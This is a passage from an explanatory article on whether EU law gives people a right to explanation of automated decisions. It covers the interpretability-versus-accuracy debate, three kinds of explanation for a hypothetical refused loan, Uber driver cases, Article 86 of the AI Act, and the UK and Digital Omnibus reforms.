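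An applicant may still have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) if a loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several and sometimes overrides it. *SCHUFA* does not specify how much reliance counts as strong, so whether the right applies will depend on how lenders use scores in practice.

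## What counts as an explanation, and the paper's effect on research and policy

Goodman and Flaxman argued that people could ask for an explanation, and that it should at a minimum describe how a model's input features, such as income or postcode, relate to its predictions. A person should be able to learn from it whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority, and which features affect the predictions most.

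Both of those questions are about the model as a whole. A bank could answer them fully without telling an applicant why it refused her, although the right in the paper's title was supposed to cover individual decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required an explanation of the result as well as the procedure. If ethnicity is not an input, other inputs can still be proxies for it, so answering the question about minorities requires comparing outcomes between groups, not just inspecting the model.

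Goodman and Flaxman relied on Jenna Burrell, who had distinguished three obstacles to explanation earlier in 2016. The first is that companies keep their methods secret. The second is that most people could not understand the code even if they saw it. The third is that machine learning finds patterns across a great many variables at once, which does not match the way people reason. Goodman and Flaxman thought that Article 13 of the GDPR, which requires companies to tell people about the processing of their data, went "some way" towards removing the first obstacle. They saw Article 12, which requires intelligible language, as an attempt to remove the second.

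Article 13 addresses secrecy only loosely, since a bank can comply without publishing its model. Goodman and Flaxman admitted in a footnote that they did not know whether companies would have to disclose their algorithms or training data. They named no provision that addresses Burrell's third obstacle and treated it as a problem for computer scientists.

### Does accuracy require opacity?

Goodman and Flaxman wrote that there is "of course a tradeoff" between how much a model can represent and how easily a person can interpret it. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are easy to interpret but capture only simple relationships. Random forests average the predictions of many decision trees, so no single tree explains a result. Goodman and Flaxman treated neural networks as the hardest case, asking "what hope is there of explaining the weights learned" in one with many layers.

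The best-known objection comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She found that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past defaults. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and Rudin's team improved performance more by using readable models to find faults in the data.

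Goodman and Flaxman's claim still holds, because it is about what a model can represent, not how well it predicts. A neural network can represent far more patterns than a points table, but the extra capacity doesn't help if repayment depends in a simple way on income and past defaults. Loan data are mostly the kind Rudin was writing about, so a bank that says it needs an opaque model should have to show the gain in accuracy. The GDPR doesn't require this, but Rudin proposed a similar rule for high-stakes decisions. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicted that enacting it would almost eliminate black boxes from those decisions.

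Rudin also distrusted the usual remedy of building a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one and presenting it as the explanation. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten. Even when they agree, they may use different factors, so the explanation can still be wrong. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not depend on race at all, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. A European lender that relies on such an imitation takes a legal risk, because the Court requires an account of the procedure the company "actually applied".

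Neural networks remain difficult to explain. Goodman and Flaxman mentioned one way around this: changing the inputs and measuring how the output responds, without looking inside the network. In 2025 a team at the AI company Anthropic instead traced some of the internal steps a language model took to reach particular answers, and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

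### One refused loan, explained three ways

A hypothetical bank gives applicants two points for each £1,000 of annual income, subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and adds three for each year at their current address. It lends to anyone with at least 66 points. A woman who earns £30,000, has missed two payments and moved house two years ago scores 36. The average applicant earns £40,000, has missed one payment, has lived at the same address for five years, and scores 80.

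| Kind of explanation | What the bank tells her |
|---|---|
| Feature influence | Compared with the average applicant, she lost 20 points on income, 15 on missed payments and 9 on time at her address |
| Counterfactual | She would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, or with no missed payments |
| Formula | The scoring rule and the 66-point threshold |

Suppose the credit agency recorded one of the missed payments by mistake. The list of influences gives the applicant a reason to check her record, but she can't tell from it whether correcting the mistake would get her the loan. The list also depends on whom the bank compares her with. If the bank had compared her with other people earning £30,000, her income would have had no influence.

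The counterfactual tells the applicant what to aim for. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defined it as a statement that the score would have been different if certain variables had had different values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. A bank can find a counterfactual by running altered data through the model until the score changes, so the method also works for neural networks and doesn't require the bank to reveal the model's weights.

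But the bank can choose from many true counterfactuals. It could tell her that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for twelve years, which is true but would not help her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore recommended giving several, chosen partly by whether the person can change the facts involved. They also wanted companies to offer counterfactuals for favourable decisions and for decisions involving a human. Even a well-chosen counterfactual describes only the current model. If the bank changes its rule before she gets a pay rise, £45,000 may not be enough.

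With the formula, she can work out everything herself. Correcting the mistake would raise her score to 51, which is still a refusal, and she would then need an income of £37,500 to be approved. She can do this only because the rule is so short. The formula of a large neural network would be no use to her, though an expert acting for her might be able to test it. The Court has also held that a formula alone is not an adequate explanation.

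France already requires an explanation somewhere between a formula and a list of influences, but only from public bodies. Under a 2016 law and a March 2017 decree, a person can ask for the parameters behind an administrative decision and, where appropriate, how they were weighted in her case. The right also applies when the algorithm only assisted an official.

### Whether explanations help

Lilian Edwards, a law professor, and Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, thought the whole debate had the wrong focus. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people get information and mistake it for a remedy. In a second article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they compared this fallacy to online consent, which was once a real protection but became a box that people tick without reading.

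Edwards and Veale argued that a right individuals must exercise themselves puts the work on them, and that in practice mainly journalists and insiders had made effective use of requests for personal data. They also argued that an explanation may not reveal what is wrong, because most bias is unintended and shows up only when someone compares many people's results, and that an explanation comes only after the harm. They preferred duties that apply while a company is designing a system, such as the GDPR's requirement to assess the risks of some kinds of processing in advance.

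The point about discrimination is hard to answer, because the woman in the example could receive all three explanations and still not know whether the bank refuses minority applicants more often than other applicants.

Some refusals result from a mistake about one person rather than from discrimination, and that person is often the only one who can recognise it. Such mistakes could be common. In Rudin's figures for COMPAS, if each of a form's 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. An audit of average outcomes would not find these errors. The Court's argument about contesting decisions is also strongest for mistakes of this kind.

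Uber drivers have used these rights with some success. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes two cases from the Netherlands. In one, six drivers asked for their data and for information about how Uber's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of its automated decisions. In the other case, four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in three of the closures, because it had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software.

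These cases also support Edwards and Veale's warning about the burden on individuals, since the drivers had to go to an appeal court. Regulators can act without waiting for individuals to sue. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a fine of 825 million euros against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. The fine is smaller than the billions Goodman and Flaxman mentioned, but large enough to support their view that penalties would change how seriously companies took the rule.

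### How the paper was used

Computer scientists treated the paper as a reason to work on interpretability. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, presented at the same 2016 workshop, cited it in saying that European rules would give people a right to explanation. Lipton then asked what form an explanation should take, and how anyone could prove it was correct and not merely soothing.

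The field of explainable AI predates the paper. DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned its large programme on the subject in 2015, a year before Goodman and Flaxman wrote. Research on explanations also did not necessarily benefit the people the right was meant to protect. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations often used explanations internally to find faults in their models, rather than showing them to users.

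Legal scholars have mostly cited the paper to dispute it. Wachter and colleagues cited it first when listing researchers who had claimed a right to explanation. It was also the only work they cited when they accused proponents of confusing the safeguards in Article 22 with the duties to inform in Articles 13 and 14. Edwards (2020) lists the paper, Wachter and colleagues' rebuttal, and her own article with Veale in her lecture slides, *A Legal Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision Making?*

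Wachter and colleagues also listed official reports and press articles that mentioned the right. A July 2016 *Wired* article about a coming "clash" between AI and Europe reported on the paper directly. Other items show only that people were discussing the idea. A European Parliament committee had referred to explanations under the GDPR in a draft report on robotics in spring 2016, before the paper appeared. The UK's data protection regulator and a House of Commons committee discussed the right later that year, but they could have learned of it from Recital 71. By January 2017, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was assuming that the right existed and attacking it as "a harmful restriction on artificial intelligence".

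The paper had its clearest effect through its critics. Wachter and Mittelstadt rebutted it, then wrote an article with Russell on what companies could usefully explain even if the law did not require it. In that article, they credited the supposed right with connecting data protection law to the older question of how to explain algorithms. The Court of Justice later suggested the same kind of explanation, though the judges may not have taken it from the article.

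### The rules in late 2026

The EU has since written a right to explanation into a binding article of the 2024 AI Act, rather than the GDPR. Article 86 applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system, such as a credit-scoring system, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. If a person affected by the decision considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

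Unlike Article 15 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated. It therefore covers a loan applicant even when a loan officer considers a credit score before deciding. Her claim is against the bank, not the agency that calculated the score, and she can use Article 86 only where other EU law does not already give her the same right.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it already applies. A bank could still argue that a right which depends on a system being "high-risk" has no effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

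The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with the more permissive Articles 22A to 22D. A company may now make most significant decisions by software alone without relying on one of the three old exceptions, though decisions based on sensitive data remain tightly restricted. The company must give the person information about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but are not bound by it.

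The European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. At present, when a company claims that an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, a court may ask whether a human could have made it equally well. Turki explains that under the proposal, the company's claim could succeed even if a human could have done so. Uber could then argue more easily that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with drivers. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move Article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions".

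The member states seem to have been unconvinced. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found in March that an early compromise text in the Council had apparently dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* mentions no change to Article 22 among the main points of the position the Council agreed in October. The Parliament has yet to agree its own position. For a *Ranking* of its members' stances on privacy, the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments they had proposed on the GDPR and the EU's ePrivacy rules.

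Another part of the proposal could matter more for explanations. It would give companies broader grounds to refuse an access request when they believe the person wants the data for something other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. These grounds could affect explanations because the right that the Court recognised in 2025 is part of the right of access. A company might be able to refuse an applicant who wants an explanation to support a discrimination claim, though it should still have to give one to an applicant who wants to contest a decision under Article 22, because the GDPR itself gives her the right to contest it.
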